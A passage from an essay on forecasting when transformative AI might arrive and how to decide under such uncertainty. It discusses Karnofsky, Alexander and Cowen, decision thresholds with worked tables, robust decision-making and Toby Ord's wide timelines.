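Other starting points give a number less directly. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and Karnofsky thinks transformative AI could raise that to 100% a year or more. He finds it reasonable to doubt so large a jump, and is especially sceptical that it will happen by 2036. But growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and in one model that extends this acceleration, growth explodes between 2043 and 2065. A reader objected that the economy has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate has fallen by about half, which seems never to have happened before.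 Karnofsky replied that from economic trends alone he would put the chance of explosive growth this century at perhaps 5–10%, and that his higher figure comes from evidence about AI.

He also considered the complaint that people have always overhyped AI. He found that the hype about human-level AI was mostly confined to 1956–1973, and that few experts afterwards expected such AI in the medium term. He answered the objection that no expert consensus supports him by saying that no field of experts studies the question, so no consensus contradicts him either.

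Karnofsky finds most of these objections too general. Some people may live just before a transformation, and a rule that rejects every dramatic claim would mislead them. This is a fair warning, but it does not show that the rule gives the wrong probability. A rule that is wrong in one century out of a thousand is very accurate, though whether it is a good rule depends on how much harm that one mistake does.

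### Inferring safety from uncertainty

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, criticizes the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. He says people reasoned this way about AI for years, acting as if advanced AI would not arrive soon because they had no idea when it would.

His main target was an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen about the consequences of AI. Cowen argues that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era foresaw where it would lead, and that nobody can foresee where AI will lead. He thinks that people who argue about the distant future for long enough wrongly come to believe they can predict it. He also thinks they become too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a changed world would hold together. He concludes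 that extinction is one distant possibility among many, and that we should "take the plunge" with AI.

Alexander looked for a sound argument in this and rejected three candidates. The first is that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the base rate is close to zero. He answers that more intelligent species have repeatedly wiped out the ones they came from, which gives a base rate close to 100%, and that choosing between these base rates requires an argument. The second is that extinction is only one of 100 possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. He imagines an alien starship approaching Earth and points out that nobody could make it safer by listing more things the aliens might want. The third is that a danger has no probability until someone proves it, which he compares to officials saying early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people.

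These replies are convincing about probabilities, but they do not cover all of Cowen's case. The episode summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) says that he wants worriers to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. This argument is about the downsides of precautions, and it could be right even if the risk is substantial. Cowen also does not expect the future to be calm. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, an essay reprinted by The Free Press, he tells Americans that they have lived in a bubble, without radical technological change, for nearly all their lives.

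### Inferring "fifty-fifty" or "soon"

Alexander ends with his own rule, that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives another figure has to make a case for it. The rule may work for meaningless words, but it fails for dates, because the next decade and each of the two after it would get 50%, for a total of 150%. Someone who understands a phrase like "in the next decade" also knows more about it than about bloxors. Alexander did not apply the rule to AI, which he said he had thought hard about, and he put the chance of extinction at 33%.

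It also doesn't follow from "nobody can rule out ten years" that the technology will take about ten years. Readers can easily mistake a lower bound on a probability for an estimate, and so think the event either more likely or less likely than the writer does. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote with moderate confidence that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and with high confidence that it had at least a 1% chance. A reader who commented on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that giving only a lower bound makes the danger sound smaller than the writer believes it is. Readers could misread Chappell's 1% in the same way. It is the least he thinks a reasonable person can say, and his own estimate could be far higher.

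### When a forecast changes a decision

*Rock is Strong*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses Scott Alexander's example of a security guard who hears a noise every night that is almost always the wind. If robbers come once in 15 years, a guard who never gets up is right on all but one of about 5,500 nights. He has the probabilities roughly correct, but he should still get up, because checking takes him only a minute and a robbery does the owner far more harm than that.

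The same reasoning applies to a technology. In the running case, let preparing for its arrival cost 1 unit, and let an arrival without preparation cause a loss of 50 that preparation would prevent. Preparing is worthwhile if

$$p\times50>1,\quad\text{or}\quad p>2\%$$

where *p* is the chance of success within ten years. Forecasters who say 2.6% and 12.5% differ almost fivefold, but both should prepare. One who says 0.9% should not, although her forecast is much closer to 2.6% than 12.5% is.

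| Loss that preparing prevents | Chance above which it pays | At 0.9% | At 2.6% | At 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | No | No | No |
| 20 | 5% | No | No | Yes |
| 50 | 2% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 200 | 0.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

So a dispute about priors sometimes doesn't affect the decision, and people can check this before spending years on it. Other inputs may matter more. If preparing prevents only half the loss of 50, the threshold doubles to 4% and the forecaster at 2.6% would no longer prepare. If preparing prevents the whole loss but has a downside of 5, because it also takes away freedoms that people value, as Cowen fears, the threshold is 10%.

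fergusq has an objection of this kind as well. Nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that does not exist yet, fergusq claims, and companies, universities and governments already take the risk seriously. If more research would prevent almost none of the loss, it would not be worth funding even at 12.5%. Chappell said he did not know enough about safety research to judge that claim, which could decide the matter whatever the date.

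If the possible loss is ten million times the cost of preparing, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify preparing, and almost no forecast is low enough to change the decision. Many people distrust arguments that rely on such tiny probabilities, and Chappell avoids needing them by using a floor of 1%.

### Plans for a range of forecasts

A forecaster whose probability is a range may be unable to decide using the threshold. Walley's range for the running case, 0 to 12.5%, falls on both sides of the 2% threshold. She could prepare on the basis of the top of the range, but then she would prepare for anything she could not show to be improbable.

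Analysts using RAND's robust decision-making look for a plan that is acceptable across the whole range. They list several plans and use a model to estimate how each would turn out in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the futures in which a promising plan does badly and try to improve the plan to handle them. They consider probabilities only after this step, by asking how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be for another plan to be better.

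Suppose the government in the running case could choose a cheaper plan, in which it trains staff and draws up designs but builds nothing yet. This plan costs 0.5 and prevents 90% of the loss.

| Plan | Cost if the technology appears | Cost if it doesn't | Expected cost at 0.9% | At 2.6% | At 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| Partial preparation | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
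| Full preparation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Partial preparation is the best plan only under the 2.6% forecast, but under the other two its expected loss is within about 0.1 of the best plan's. The three forecasters could therefore agree to prepare partially without settling their dispute. Doing nothing is slightly better than partial preparation at 0.9% but far worse at 12.5%.

A robust plan is usually not the best plan for the world people end up in. Here, partial preparation wastes 0.5 if the technology does not appear and leaves a loss of 5 if it does. Some problems also have no useful partial solution. Half a sea wall, for example, does not keep out half the flood. Analysts still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, which is a judgement about probability, though a much rougher one than a forecast. If they add a future in which the technology appears next month,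 before anyone can train staff, partial preparation may no longer be acceptable.

### Ord's broad timelines

Ord applies similar reasoning to AI. His distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, with about a one in five chance in the next five years. He thinks the evidence cannot support anything much narrower, and that people should plan for the whole range instead of arguing over whether a short or a long forecast is right.

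Ord expects governments to make two mistakes with a range this wide. A minister may pick whichever date suits her, because experts consider it credible. He compares her to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or she may wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until the technology is almost here and only crude responses are left.

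Ord recommends hedging against an early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, by giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments and academics hedge too little. People who already work on AI risk may hedge too much, and neglect work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. If AI arrives in 2035, different companies and governments may be in charge, so plans that depend on today's leaders could be useless.

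Ord's example is a book that needs about five years to have an effect. With a one in five chance that AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It is still the better choice if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as a project that has its effect immediately. Ord admits that early work has a further advantage because it is more neglected now than it will be later.

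One reader accepted that distributions should be wide but thought most people should still concentrate on early dates. The reader gave AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and said that other experts' views hardly changed these figures. If the book has a 50% chance of coming too late, it must do twice as much good as the quick project, rather than 1.25 times as much. The reader also argued that early arrivals are more dangerous and easier to plan for, and that work aimed at them is usually still useful if AI comes late. Another reader disputed the last point because AI companies have used the prospect of early arrival to justify racing ahead.

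This critic's distribution is still fairly broad, with half its probability beyond five years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a much narrower view in early 2025, when he said that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. If "almost certainly" means 95%, getting there from Ord's one in five takes a likelihood ratio of 76. Ord's median implies a chance of a little under one half within the next ten years, so a sceptic who puts that chance below 1% needs a ratio of roughly 80 against an early date. The milestones differ somewhat, but either view needs much stronger evidence than Ord thinks anyone has.
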